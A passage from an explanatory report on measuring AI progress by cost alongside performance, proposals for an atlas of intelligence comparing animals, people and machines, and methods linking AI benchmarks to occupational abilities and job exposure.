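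Suppose a bakery wants a program to predict how much bread it will sell. Program A saves $1,000 of waste a month and costs $200 a month to run. Program B is more accurate, saves $1,100 and costs $500. A is worth $800 a month to the bakery, and B is worth $600. Now suppose a chain of 100 such bakeries can run one copy of either program for all its shops at the same cost. A is worth $99,800 a month to the chain, and B is worth $109,500. A benchmark that ranked the programs by accuracy would put B first, which is the right choice for the chain but the wrong one for the single bakery.

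Some of the costs fall on people who never chose the system. A company that replaces its telephone staff with a voice menu saves on wages, but its customers lose time and get frustrated. People who rely on a navigation program may lose some of their sense of direction. The formula can include these costs only after someone decides whose costs to count.

### Building once and adapting many times

Early speech recognition programs needed hours of adjustment for each new user, and later ones did not. To capture the difference, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues separate the system cost, C, which the makers pay once to invent and build the system, from the application cost, Cʲ, which arises again for each user or use j:

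total cost = C + Σ Cʲ

Suppose one dictation program costs $20,000 to build and $500 to adjust for each user. A more general one costs $200,000 to build and $50 per user.

| Users | Adjustable program | General program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $25,000 ($2,500 each) | $200,500 ($20,050 each) |
| 400 | $220,000 ($550 each) | $220,000 ($550 each) |
| 5,000 | $2,520,000 ($504 each) | $450,000 ($90 each) |

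With 10 users, the general program costs eight times as much in total as the other. With 400 the two cost the same, and with 5,000 the general program costs less than a fifth as much. As the building cost is spread over more users, the average cost per user approaches the application cost, which is $50 for the general program and $500 for the other. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues conclude that when a system has many possible uses, its makers should spend more at the start to make it general and easy to adapt.

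The makers have to guess the number of users before they build anything, and a company that expects 100 customers would be right to choose the cheaper program. Application costs can also differ widely. Installing a speech recogniser on another phone costs almost nothing, but moving it from English to German takes new recordings, new training and knowledge of German. The framework accounts for this by giving each use its own cost, though somebody still has to estimate them all.

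### The Pareto front

Often nobody knows the utility function, or it differs between users. Researchers can then compare systems by finding the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system beats on one dimension without being worse on another. If one translation program is both cheaper and more accurate than a second, the second is off the front and no sensible user would choose it. If the first is cheaper but less accurate, both may be on the front, and the choice depends on the user.

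Martínez-Plumed and colleagues show why this matters with MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Many systems published after 2014 make more errors than people do, although earlier systems had already reached human level. Error rates alone don't explain why researchers built these later systems, some of which may have been cheaper, faster or easier to adapt. When the group plotted error against power consumption for 22 papers, most systems were still off the front of best trade-offs between the two, but some chips designed to save energy were on it.

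A straight line between points on the front can include combinations of score and cost that no user can achieve. Suppose program P scores 60 and costs $100 to train, while program R scores 80 and costs $400. A user who tosses a coin before each task to decide which one to run will score 70 on average. A straight line between P and R would put the cost of that score at $250, but the user has to train both programs, which costs $500. Training only R would cost less and score 80, so the front between P and R is a step.

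The shape of the front can determine whether a new system counts as progress. Suppose program Q scores 65 and costs $250. If the front is a step, Q is on it, because no other program scores above 60 for less than $400. If users could buy any mixture of P and R, Q would be off the front, because a $250 mixture would already score 70. Such mixtures are possible when users pay only for the work each program does, for example by renting both by the task.

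According to the framework, a new system can count as progress in any of three ways:

- It moves the front in a region that some real user cares about, for example by reaching the same score with less compute.
- It lies slightly behind the front but has settings that let one system cover many trade-offs, so users don't have to own several.
- It lies slightly behind the front but works very differently from the leaders, and so may overtake them if the current approach stalls.

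The last of these is the hardest to apply, because someone could call almost any lagging method a promising alternative, and the group offers no measure of how different a method must be to qualify. The front is also useful outside research, because if a powerful capability appears at very low cost, malicious actors will soon be able to afford it.

### The AlphaGo series

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried the framework on DeepMind's programs for board games. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee played the Go professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. AlphaZero used a similar method to master chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The group first checked which resources DeepMind's papers had disclosed:

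| | Fan | Lee | Master | Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Knowledge | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Software | partly | no | no | partly | no |
| Hardware | no | no | no | no | no |
| Manipulation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Computation | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly |
| Performance | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |

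They judged that network and time did not apply. With so many gaps, they could plot only three dimensions: playing strength as an Elo rating, compute, and human help.

The programs ran on different chips, so the group needed a way to convert between them. Using figures from a Google paper, they treated one second-generation TPU (a chip that Google designs for neural networks) as equal to 3 first-generation TPUs, 36 graphics processors or 180 ordinary processors. By this measure, one graphics processor equals 5 ordinary processors, and one first-generation TPU equals 60.

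Converting compute and energy into a single unit hides differences in how much of each a system uses. Google DeepMind (2017) reports that AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 graphics processors and AlphaGo Lee on 48 TPUs. Fan's machine was equivalent to 880 ordinary processors and, if the TPUs were first-generation, Lee's was equivalent to 2,880. Fan's machine had a rated power of over 40,000 watts and Lee's about 10,000. On that assumption about the TPUs, Lee's machine used more than three times as much compute as Fan's but only about a quarter as much energy, so a plot of compute will rank the two programs differently from a plot of energy.

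The group used a stranger measure for human help, the Elo rating of the players from whom the program had learned. A program that learned from stronger players therefore counted as having received more help. This separates AlphaGo Zero, which did not learn from human players, from the earlier versions. But it would give the same value to a program that studied a hundred games by strong players as to one that studied a million, and it leaves out the engineers' help.

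On this plot, AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero formed the front. AlphaGo Fan was not on it because AlphaGo Zero played better with less compute and no human help. In the 2022 revision, AlphaGo Master replaced AlphaGo Lee, which was no longer on the front for the same reasons. The programs hadn't changed, so the difference presumably comes from the estimates of compute.

The group also discloses a large omission in the revision. Most of the compute behind AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero went into self-play, in which the programs played against themselves to produce training games. Only AlphaZero's paper made that amount explicit, so the group left self-play out for every version. This favours AlphaGo Zero in particular, because self-play replaced the human games. The plot treats the program as needing no human help but leaves out the compute that made this possible.

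### Why AlphaZero was off the front

AlphaZero was not on the front in either version of the plot, though many researchers regarded it as a breakthrough. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it was given only the rules, started from random play, and reached a superhuman level in several games within 24 hours. The strongest chess programs of the time relied on methods that experts had refined by hand over decades.

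Martínez-Plumed and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to generality. The earlier programs could play only Go, whereas AlphaZero was more general. The plot had no axis for generality, so it compared the programs only as Go players.

This result is awkward for a framework meant to measure what performance benchmarks neglect. But the fault lies more in the plot than in the framework, which could already count generality by separating system cost from application cost. If the group had counted the cost of playing three games instead of one, users of AlphaGo Zero would have borne the cost of rebuilding it for chess and for shogi. AlphaZero might then have had the lowest total cost. The group had no figures for the rebuilding because nobody had done it.

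A separate axis for generality would have required an agreed way to measure it, which the 2018 paper treats as an open question. A benchmark that gives most of its weight to a few tasks isn't general, and one that gives equal weight to every possible task can't distinguish between algorithms, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that they all perform equally well on average.

### The Atari systems

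For the other case study, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues collected published systems for the Atari games, mostly from the Electronic Frontier Foundation's list. The papers regularly reported data and performance, but of the 20 groups of systems in the disclosure table, only three gave their compute in full, and none described its hardware. Where the figures were missing, the group estimated training time from the type of method, similar systems or comparisons in later papers.

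They found that the front consisted of variants of REACTOR, a fast-learning system from 2017, together with ES FF, which trains for only an hour, and Best Linear, an early system from 2012. They also thought that researchers had mostly ignored compute at first and had become more interested in efficiency later. The revision includes the numbers behind the plot, among them these:

| System | Training, in CPU-days | Median score, human = 100 |
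|---|---|---|
| Best Linear | 17 | 14 |
| ES FF | 0.04 | 40 |
| A3C FF, one-day version | 1 | 79 |
| REACTOR | 2 | 186 |
| REACTOR, longer training | 4 | 292 |
| Rainbow | 40 | 232 |

By these figures, Best Linear doesn't belong on the front, because ES FF scores higher with far less training. The revision's text still places Best Linear on it.

The group joined the points on this front with straight lines, which it had not done on the AlphaGo front, because a user can train one system for half of the benchmark's dozens of games and another for the rest, using half of each system's training time. On a line between ES FF and REACTOR, one day of training corresponds to a score of about 110. The one-day version of A3C scored 79, so it falls below the line, though it would have been on a stepped front. The calculation is approximate because medians don't combine the way averages do. Test conditions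 also differed between systems. REACTOR scored 186 when its games began with a short random delay and 154 when they began from positions that people had reached.

The compute column has a more serious problem. ES FF supposedly processed a billion frames of play in one hour on one processor, or about 280,000 frames a second. That is hardly plausible, so the figure is probably the elapsed time for many processors working together. Similarly, A3C ran 16 workers for four days, but the table lists 4 CPU-days instead of 64. REACTOR's longer run used ten workers for four days. If each worker counts as one processor, the run took 40 CPU-days, the same as the table lists for Rainbow, and REACTOR's tenfold advantage disappears.

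The front is still useful because REACTOR scores higher than Rainbow for a similar amount of compute. But the ranking depends on whether one counts days or processors, and the original papers don't give enough detail to determine it.

The group tried two more cases in the revision and met the same obstacle. Papers on labelling ImageNet photographs often gave a figure for compute, but it might be training time or a count of operations, so the group had to use measurements that other researchers had made of the networks under the same conditions. The makers of Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant did not directly publish figures for any of the resources. The group relied on outside tests, such as one that put about 5,000 questions to each assistant, and could not draw a front.

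### DAWNBench and the cost of one fixed result

The 2018 paper mentions a simpler alternative, measuring how long a whole system takes to reach a given quality. DAWNBench, a contest that ran from November 2017 to April 2018, did this for several tasks. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) describes the rules for ImageNet. Teams trained a program until the right label was among its five best guesses for 93 per cent of the photographs. The organisers then compared the training time and, for teams that rented machines in the public cloud, the price in dollars. They also measured the time and cost of labelling one more photograph.

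Because DAWNBench fixed the accuracy and measured cost in dollars, it needed neither a value for accuracy nor a conversion rate between chips. But it measured cost at only one level of performance. It also timed only the successful run and not the failed attempts before it, so a team could spend months on tuning and still report a low cost.

MLPerf continued DAWNBench's approach after the contest ended. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) credits DAWNBench as the first competition to use time to train, and follows a similar approach with more varied tasks and stricter rules for comparing hardware. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) does not treat DAWNBench as a current source after March 2020 and recommends MLPerf instead.

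### Green AI

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, came to the subject because of carbon emissions, and because rising training costs were shutting students and poorer universities out of research. They used the term "Red AI" for work that in effect buys better results with more compute. Their formula for the cost of a result R is:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments the team ran to find good settings. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A team that doubles E, uses five times as much data and runs twice as many experiments multiplies its total cost by 2 × 5 × 2, or 20. The formula leaves out some factors, such as how often the program goes through the data, but it includes the experiments, which DAWNBench left out and which can make up most of the total. In one Google project,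 researchers trained over 12,800 networks to find a good design.

Schwartz and colleagues also sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences to see what researchers were aiming for. Better accuracy was the main claim in 90 per cent of the papers from ACL (language), 80 per cent from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75 per cent from CVPR (vision). Only 10 per cent of the ACL papers and 20 per cent of the CVPR papers claimed a gain in efficiency. The sample is small, but it supports the 2018 group's complaint about incentives.

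Schwartz and colleagues wanted a measure of efficiency that could be compared across laboratories. Carbon emissions depend on the local power supply, and electricity use and running time depend on the machine. The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network, doesn't depend on the machine, but it can be a misleading guide to the amount of computation. AlexNet, for example, has more parameters than the later network ResNet but needs far fewer operations. Schwartz and colleagues therefore recommended counting all the floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of decimal numbers) used to produce a result, including those in failed experiments.

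By this count, one later network used almost 35 per cent more operations than ResNet and gained half a percentage point in accuracy. Counting operations would also have removed the need for an exchange rate in the AlphaGo study. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores memory and that two implementations of the same model may need very different amounts of work. It also does not determine energy use, since the electricity per operation can vary greatly between chips, as the AlphaGo machines show.

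*Green AI* covers far fewer costs than the 2018 framework, and its formula omits human help and expert knowledge. The July 2019 version cites neither that framework nor DAWNBench, so Schwartz and colleagues apparently reached the idea independently. Their narrower scope may have been wise. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* observes that compute is "unusually quantifiable", while data and better algorithms are hard to track.

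### What people report now

Some leaderboards have since begun to report cost routinely, usually in dollars. ARC Prize lists the cost per task next to each system's score on its grid puzzles. In December 2025 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a task. A year earlier, a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 88 per cent at an estimated $4,500 a task. A graph of the best score by year would show the gain of 2.5 points but not the nearly 400-fold fall in cost, which is the kind of progress that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues said the usual graphs were missing.

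The same idea has spread to agents, language models that use tools over many steps and can be expensive to run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that evaluators should always plot an agent's accuracy against its cost, because agents with similar accuracy could differ in cost by almost a factor of 100. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers at Princeton launched in 2025, draws a Pareto front for each of its benchmarks.

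Other studies hold performance fixed, as DAWNBench did, and track the price of achieving it. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Hans Gundlach, estimated that the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. These estimates differ so much that the choice of tasks and models must matter a great deal, and neither range is safe to extrapolate for long.

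A price per task corresponds to the application cost in the 2018 framework. It doesn't show what the maker spent to build the model, and a company can set its price above or below what the computation costs. Life-cycle accounting is also incomplete. *Green AI* (2025), a November review with the same title as Schwartz and colleagues' paper, concludes that the field still lacks a synthesis that maps each phase of an AI system's life to the standard stages of environmental assessment, from mining raw materials to reusing old equipment.

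Computation is now the easiest of the eight resources for buyers to compare. A price usually includes hardware and network costs too, but doesn't list them separately. Companies that sell leading models seldom disclose their software in full or how long development took, and they say little about the knowledge their experts supplied through instructions and hand-written rules. More surprisingly, the makers of today's largest language models rarely say what text they trained on or how many hours people spent correcting the answers, although DeepMind's AlphaGo papers reported data and human help for every version.

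## The proposed atlas of intelligence

Comparing systems by their scores and costs requires collecting those figures in one place. In 2017, sixteen researchers in philosophy, psychology, robotics and computer science proposed a collection called an atlas of intelligence, which would cover animals and people as well as AI (Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2018, *Mapping Intelligence*).

The atlas would combine an inventory of systems (from crows to chess programs), a catalogue of behavioural tests, and a repository of the results. Users would then draw their own maps, much as someone with a table of towns can plot them by latitude and longitude or by rainfall and population.

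Suppose the inventory contains a rat, a child and a robot vacuum cleaner, and the catalogue contains a maze and a test of remembering where an object is hidden. If the repository held all six results, a user could plot maze scores against memory scores, with one point each for the rat, the child and the vacuum cleaner. If nobody had given the vacuum cleaner the memory test, it would be missing from that map.

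### What a map would be for

In 2017 a *Business Insider* headline quoted the head of AI at Facebook as saying that, in general intelligence, "we're not even close to a rat". Others had made rat-level intelligence their goal. Bhatnagar and colleagues complained that people who make such remarks never specify which abilities they mean. They wanted to compare the rat's whole profile of abilities with a program's to see where the two differ.

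They also thought people had misjudged progress because nobody had a measured record of it. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that gardeners, receptionists and cooks would have secure jobs for decades, since perception and movement seemed out of reach for machines. By 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng was predicting that AI could soon automate most mental tasks that take a person less than a second.

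Human abilities change too. Average IQ has risen in many countries, and people who rely on satellite navigation may be losing their sense of direction. A map with dates would show these changes alongside changes in AI. It could also include people who work with digital assistants and may have abilities that existing tests miss. Another proposed use was in ethics. If two creatures are close together on a map but people treat them very differently, someone should be able to explain why.

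The group wanted the atlas to cover almost anything that behaves. It would include plants as living systems and corporations as artificial ones, along with swarms, teams, people with implants, extinct species and old programs. It would also include aliens and fictional beings, for the sake of speculation.

### Results first, theories later

Researchers disagree about which abilities exist, so Bhatnagar and colleagues proposed that dimensions should come from observations and not depend on any particular theory, instead of choosing a list of abilities themselves. The repository would record, for example, that a crow solved 14 of 20 detour problems, rather than assign the crow a level of spatial ability. One user could then average the detour and maze results into a spatial axis, while another could count the same detour results as planning.

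Users could also combine behaviour with other properties, such as body size or the amount of computation a program needs. In ADeLe, by contrast, the scales come before the test results.

The rule cannot eliminate theory. Anyone who writes a detour test already has some idea of what solving detours involves, and whoever compiles the catalogue decides whether it has thirty memory tests and two social ones. Bhatnagar and colleagues conceded that every measurement rests on assumptions and asked contributors to state them as openly as possible. Users can then debate those assumptions, but they still have no results for tests that were left out.

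### Drawn maps and measured maps

The group collected maps made by others and found a trade-off between coverage and measurement. Its main example compares two of these maps.

Murray Shanahan, who studies AI and cognition, drew one map of minds for a 2016 essay. It plots very different kinds of mind by human-likeness and consciousness. Shanahan positioned them by judgement, because nobody had measured either quantity. The other map uses a 2007 experiment in which Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to human children, chimpanzees and orangutans. One axis shows results on physical problems and the other shows results on social ones. Every point is based on tests, but the map covers only these three groups.

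The rest of the collection follows a similar pattern:

| Map | What it covers | Where the positions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder of nature, 1579 | All living things, in ranks | Belief |
| Star-shaped plots with four dimensions | Several organisms and robots | Judgement |
| Working memory | Crows and monkeys | Tests |
| Reasoning against number skills | People, as they age and across generations | Tests |
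| How much mind people see in others | Robots, animals, people, the dead | A survey of opinion |

The last map has wide coverage and real data, but the data are survey respondents' ratings of how much each character could act and how much it could feel. A robot's position therefore shows what the public thinks of robots, which may be very different from what the robot can do.

Moravec's chart of computing power also covers a wide range, from living creatures to machines, by comparing hardware instead of behaviour. Measuring behaviour is harder because every subject has to take the same test, or tests that researchers can link. The ape experiment met that condition by testing only three groups, all of which could work with the same objects and experimenters.

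### Humans at 100 per cent

Two of the maps with real data show how well AI programs play Atari games, with human performance fixed at 100 per cent. Bhatnagar and colleagues called this a Ptolemaic model, after the ancient astronomer who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They accepted it for comparing programs with each other, since human scores make results from different games roughly comparable, but objected to using it to compare programs with people.

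Part of the problem is what the charts plot scores against. One uses the number of game frames a program has seen, and its axis runs far beyond the few million frames that a person needs at most. The other uses the year in which researchers introduced each technique, which has no equivalent for humans.

Using one species' results as the 100 per cent mark also hides that species' own strengths and weaknesses, because it then appears equally good at everything. Suppose a child solves 10 of 20 physical problems and 16 of 20 social ones, while a chimpanzee solves 10 and 8. If the child's results are the reference, the chimpanzee scores 100 per cent on physical problems and 50 per cent on social ones. If the chimpanzee's results are the reference, the child scores 100 and 200 per cent. Plotting the raw scores avoids this problem, but those scores depend on how hard the testers made the problems.

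Chollet took nearly the opposite view a year later, arguing that the human range of tasks is the one researchers can meaningfully assess. The map of crows and monkeys is a small counterexample, because comparing their memories doesn't require a human score. But people chose to test working memory after studying it in themselves, so the comparison still partly reflects a human viewpoint.

### Asking the future users

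Before building anything, Bhatnagar and colleagues surveyed researchers and other potential users in AI, animal cognition, psychology, philosophy, design and other fields. They asked about the items in lists they had drawn up, which in the published version contain ten motivations, nine applications, eight properties of the dimensions and seven kinds of system.

The 2018 paper describes the answers as positive in general but gives no number of respondents and no ratings, and refers readers to a separate report, *A First Survey on an Atlas of Intelligence*. The researchers used the answers to look for omissions, duplicates and features that nobody wanted, not to prove that the lists were right, and paid most attention to written comments from the more critical respondents. The responses made them more interested in showing collective intelligence. The paper includes a chart of two imaginary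 teams that plots each member's IQ against their sensitivity to other people.

The group concluded that it had enough reason to begin, starting with the easier parts. A favourable survey is weak support for that, because people can approve of a free resource without committing to anything. The atlas also needed people to supply results, and the paper's summary doesn't include the number of respondents who would have done so.

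### A landscape that ends at human level

An earlier group had made a map with human-level intelligence as the goal. In October 2009, researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence met at the University of Tennessee to plan a roadmap for it. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) explain in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that a technology roadmap usually shows one path from a known starting point to an agreed goal. The group had neither at first, so they mapped the area in between without choosing a path.

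The vertical axis of their landscape shows the stages through which children develop, according to the psychologist Jean Piaget:

- from birth to 2, perceiving and moving
- from 2 to 6, forming mental images and using language
- from 6 to adolescence, reasoning about classes and numbers
- from adolescence, deductive logic and hypothetical cases

The horizontal axis comes from Lev Vygotsky, who studied how children learn from the people around them. It starts with talking to oneself, which gradually becomes silent thought, then moves to doing things with help that are slightly too hard to do alone, and ends with using a culture's tools, such as books and calculators. Full human-level intelligence is in the top right corner.

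The horizontal axis is weaker than the vertical one. Adams and colleagues introduce its three ideas as basic concepts in Vygotsky's theory. A child may need help with a hard task and use a calculator on the same afternoon, so it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be halfway along. The vertical axis fits children well but machines less well. A chatbot can handle deductive logic, which belongs to the last stage, without ever having grasped an object or crawled, which belong to the first.

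Adams and colleagues listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning, emotion and building things, but declined to put them in order. Robotics researchers often begin with perception and movement, while researchers who favour logic begin with language and inference, so any fixed order would have favoured one camp.

They then described seven scenarios for testing progress. In one, a program has to learn video games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and a controller. ARC-AGI-3 set much the same challenge in 2026. In another scenario, a robot or a virtual character attends a preschool. In a third, a system works through the school reading curriculum, beginning with picture books, and takes the children's tests.

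Adams and colleagues' landscape includes no animals and no results, so Bhatnagar and colleagues, who don't cite it, would have called it figurative. The two groups also disagreed about measurement. Adams and colleagues thought general intelligence varies so much among people that a comprehensive and detailed measuring system was practically impossible, so they settled for a broad goal. The atlas depended on the hope that many small measurements could be combined.

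### The European Commission's collection

Two of the sixteen, Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, went on to build a database called the AIcollaboratory. Martínez-Plumed worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which had launched the AI Watch project to monitor AI in Europe. *Methodology to Monitor the Evolution of AI Technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez, 2020) describes the database, which has the atlas's three parts: an inventory, a catalogue of tests and a store of results.

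In *Tracking AI*, a 2020 conference paper, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez explain that each result has a "who", a "what" and a "how". For example, a record might link an Atari-playing program (who) to one game (what) and the procedure for testing it (how). The paper cites the atlas proposal as an analysis of what the research community needed. It also uses an idea from item response theory, that abilities are hidden quantities connecting systems with tasks.

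The team gathered its data from existing collections, mainly Papers with Code, OpenML and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's list. It could download much of this automatically, so the database was easy to fill, but nearly all of the data concerned machine learning. The plan in the conference paper still included natural intelligence, and the project page of the Universitat Politècnica de València, where Hernández-Orallo works, still mentions humans and animals. The Commission's report covers only AI systems, their hybrids and groups of them. It illustrates the database with graphs of benchmark results by system and of progress over time, which older collections could already provide.

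On 25 November 2019 the Collaboratory's database held 1,800 systems, 581 tasks and 6,720 results. A table with a result for every system on every task would have had more than a million entries, so at least 99.3 per cent of it was empty. The average system had fewer than four results. Much of the data was probably too sparse for the method behind Epoch's index, which needs at least four scores per model, and therefore too sparse for a map of abilities.

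The team planned yearly updates and yearly workshops. AI Watch's undated *AI Collaboratory* page describes the database as "being created" and mentions plans to connect benchmark results with research activity and with jobs and skills.

### A second atlas with a different purpose

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which had supported the 2018 proposal, later returned to the idea under almost the same name, the Atlas of Intelligences. The Centre describes it as a single, accessible resource that would collect and synthesise research on intelligence from many disciplines. A biologist could use it, for example, to find out what anthropologists have learned about social intelligence. The new atlas would be a guide to published research, whereas the 2018 atlas was meant to store test results from which users could draw maps.

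The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the work, which began with the centre asking potential users what made research on intelligence hard to follow and what further resources they would value. *The Atlas of Intelligences*, a white paper by Boyle, Cooperrider and colleagues, reports the results and discusses the prospects for such a resource. Three of its five authors had also signed the 2018 proposal. The paper singles out the difficulty of finding and interpreting research from very different fields, a more modest problem than measuring a crow and a robot on one scale.

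The centre calls the survey a first step. Its *Kinds of intelligence* programme, which includes the atlas, still ultimately aims to map the space of possible intelligences. Another project at the centre, RECOG-AI, continued the work on measurement from 2021 to 2023. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded the project, which aimed to build a framework and benchmarks for the abilities of AI systems.

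### Why a full atlas did not follow

In 2020, the builders of the Collaboratory identified two risks. They wrote that many such projects soon close because they fail to attract enough momentum, funding or popularity, but they hoped that the Commission's backing would protect theirs. They also warned that there are many possible hierarchies of abilities and that researchers would keep revising them.

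Judging from what the database contained, the lack of shared tests was probably the greater obstacle. Bhatnagar and colleagues had already noted that few test batteries work across species, or even across AI systems. Item response theory needs subjects that have taken more than one test. Many programs have taken two AI benchmarks, but hardly any subject has taken both a photograph-labelling benchmark and a memory test for crows, so no statistical method can connect the two. The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that gives AI agents tasks from animal research, was one attempt to provide shared tests. *Tracking AI* lists it among the existing projects that cover only part of the field.

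The atlas would also have been hard to keep up to date. OpenML could grow because a program can run on a new dataset in minutes, but giving chimpanzees a new test takes trained staff, consent from a zoo or sanctuary, and months of work. The atlas was also meant to include extinct species and old programs. Extinct animals can't take new tests and many old programs no longer run, so each new test would have left more gaps in their records.

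Disagreement about dimensions may have mattered less at the start, because users were free to choose their own. But a laboratory with a limited budget has to decide which tests to run, and it needs some agreement with other laboratories to put their results on the same map. There is little sign of that agreement. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a review that Hernández-Orallo also worked on, finds that even within AI, evaluators have split into separate schools with conflicting terms. *Mathematics of Intelligences 2024* (2025), a white paper from the mathematics institute IPAM, reports that the fields studying animals, people, groups and machines remain largely disconnected, mainly because they lack a common framework.

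Funding for the wider subject continued. *TWCF Launches Three Global Diverse Intelligences Research Hubs* announced in October 2025 that the Templeton World Charity Foundation was investing nearly $2.8 million in centres at Princeton, St Andrews and Macquarie universities. The foundation's *Diverse Intelligences Strategic Evaluation* describes the hubs and a fellowship scheme as the last activities in the programme's current phase. The foundation may have thought that researchers needed to work together before they could share an atlas, but neither the grant nor the hubs are evidence that it considered and rejected one.

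## Linking benchmarks to human abilities and jobs

People and programs had taken hardly any of the same tests, so two groups of researchers used judgment to link AI benchmarks to human abilities. They asked which abilities each benchmark involves, looked up which abilities each occupation needs, and scored each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much progress in AI would affect it. AI could replace workers in a highly exposed occupation or make them more productive.

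### Felten, Raj and Seamans

*A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018) estimated which occupations AI had changed most between 2010 and 2015. An earlier draft, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (2017), explained the method.

They started with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's collection of benchmark scores, which covers 16 categories of AI. They measured progress on each benchmark with a logarithmic function of the error rate, so cutting errors from 20 to 10 per cent counts as much as cutting them from 2 to 1 per cent. They then combined the benchmarks in each category into one rate of progress, which they called a slope.

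| Category | Slope |
|---|---|
| Real-time video games | 0.271 |
| Image recognition | 0.230 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.189 |
| Answering questions about images | 0.149 |
| Generating images | 0.0925 |
| Speech recognition | 0.081 |
| Abstract strategy games | 0.018 |
| Language modeling | 0.0127 |
| Translation | 0.0091 |
| Seven others, including conversation and writing programs | 0 |

The seven zeros stand for missing data. The foundation had published little or nothing about past progress in those categories, so Felten and colleagues treated their progress as zero.

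The occupation data came from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor has maintained since the 1990s. For each occupation, it rates the importance and prevalence of 52 abilities, including mathematical reasoning, oral comprehension and finger dexterity.

The remaining step was to decide which categories of AI are relevant to which abilities. The three authors combined the opinions of several computer science PhD students with their own best estimates. They called the resulting table of links rudimentary and planned to survey academic experts for a better one. To score an occupation, they multiplied the progress affecting each ability by that ability's weight in the occupation and added up the results.

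### A worked example

Suppose there are two benchmarks, labelling photographs and answering questions about pictures, and two abilities, vision and comprehension. Progress has been 6 on the first benchmark and 2 on the second. An expert judges that labelling needs only vision, while answering questions needs both.

| Benchmark | Progress | Vision | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | 6 | 1 | 0 |
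| Answering questions about pictures | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the progress figures by the table of links gives progress for each ability. Vision gets 6 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 8, and comprehension gets 6 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. Multiplying these ability figures by each job's weights gives the job's exposure.

| Job | Vision | Comprehension | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel sorter | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 |
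| Clerk who answers letters | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 |

The sorter's exposure score is far higher than the clerk's, but a second expert might argue that labelling a photograph also needs comprehension, because the program has to match a picture to a word. Changing that 0 to a 1 raises comprehension from 2 to 8, and both jobs then score 8. Missing data can matter just as much. If nobody had recorded progress on the second benchmark and its slope were 0, the clerk's exposure would fall from 2.6 to 0.6.

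### Pilots at the top, models at the bottom

In the draft, the most affected occupations were airline pilots, physicists, surgeons, commercial pilots and air traffic controllers. The least affected were models, telemarketers and locker-room attendants, followed by people who grade farm produce. Food servers and cleaners were also in the bottom ten.

The slopes probably explain much of this. The steepest were for video games and image recognition, which moves jobs that need good eyesight and quick reactions up the ranking. When Felten and colleagues simulated an advance in real-time video games alone, airline pilots again came first, surgeons second and dentists fourth. Telemarketers' work is mostly conversation, for which the slope was 0.

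To check the scores, they looked at which occupations the US Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to redefine in 2018, reasoning that AI would have changed those jobs most. Three of the ten most affected occupations were due for redefinition, and none of the ten least affected were. Across all occupations, the correlation between score and redefinition was only 0.07, which is statistically significant by the usual test but accounts for about half of 1 per cent of the variation. There are also many reasons to redefine a job besides AI.

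The scores had no significant correlation with changes in employment from 2010 to 2016, but a negative one with wages (−0.17). Felten, Raj and Seamans suggested that AI might depress pay in the affected occupations, but warned against reading too much into the result. *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the same researchers, used a newer version of the measure and reported a small positive change in wages instead. Neither result is strong enough to establish how AI affects pay.

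### Tolan and colleagues add a layer

The second study came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the Universitat Politècnica de València. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, first circulated it as a working paper in 2020. Its six authors included Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, and the benchmarks came from their AIcollaboratory, the database that grew out of the atlas proposal. The framework has four layers:

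| Layer | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | 328 | ImageNet, RoboCup |
| Cognitive abilities | 14 | Planning, navigation |
| Work tasks | 59 | Writing letters, lifting people |
| Occupations | 119 | Waiters, lawyers |

O*NET supplied some of the tasks, and the rest came from two surveys that asked workers what they do and how often.

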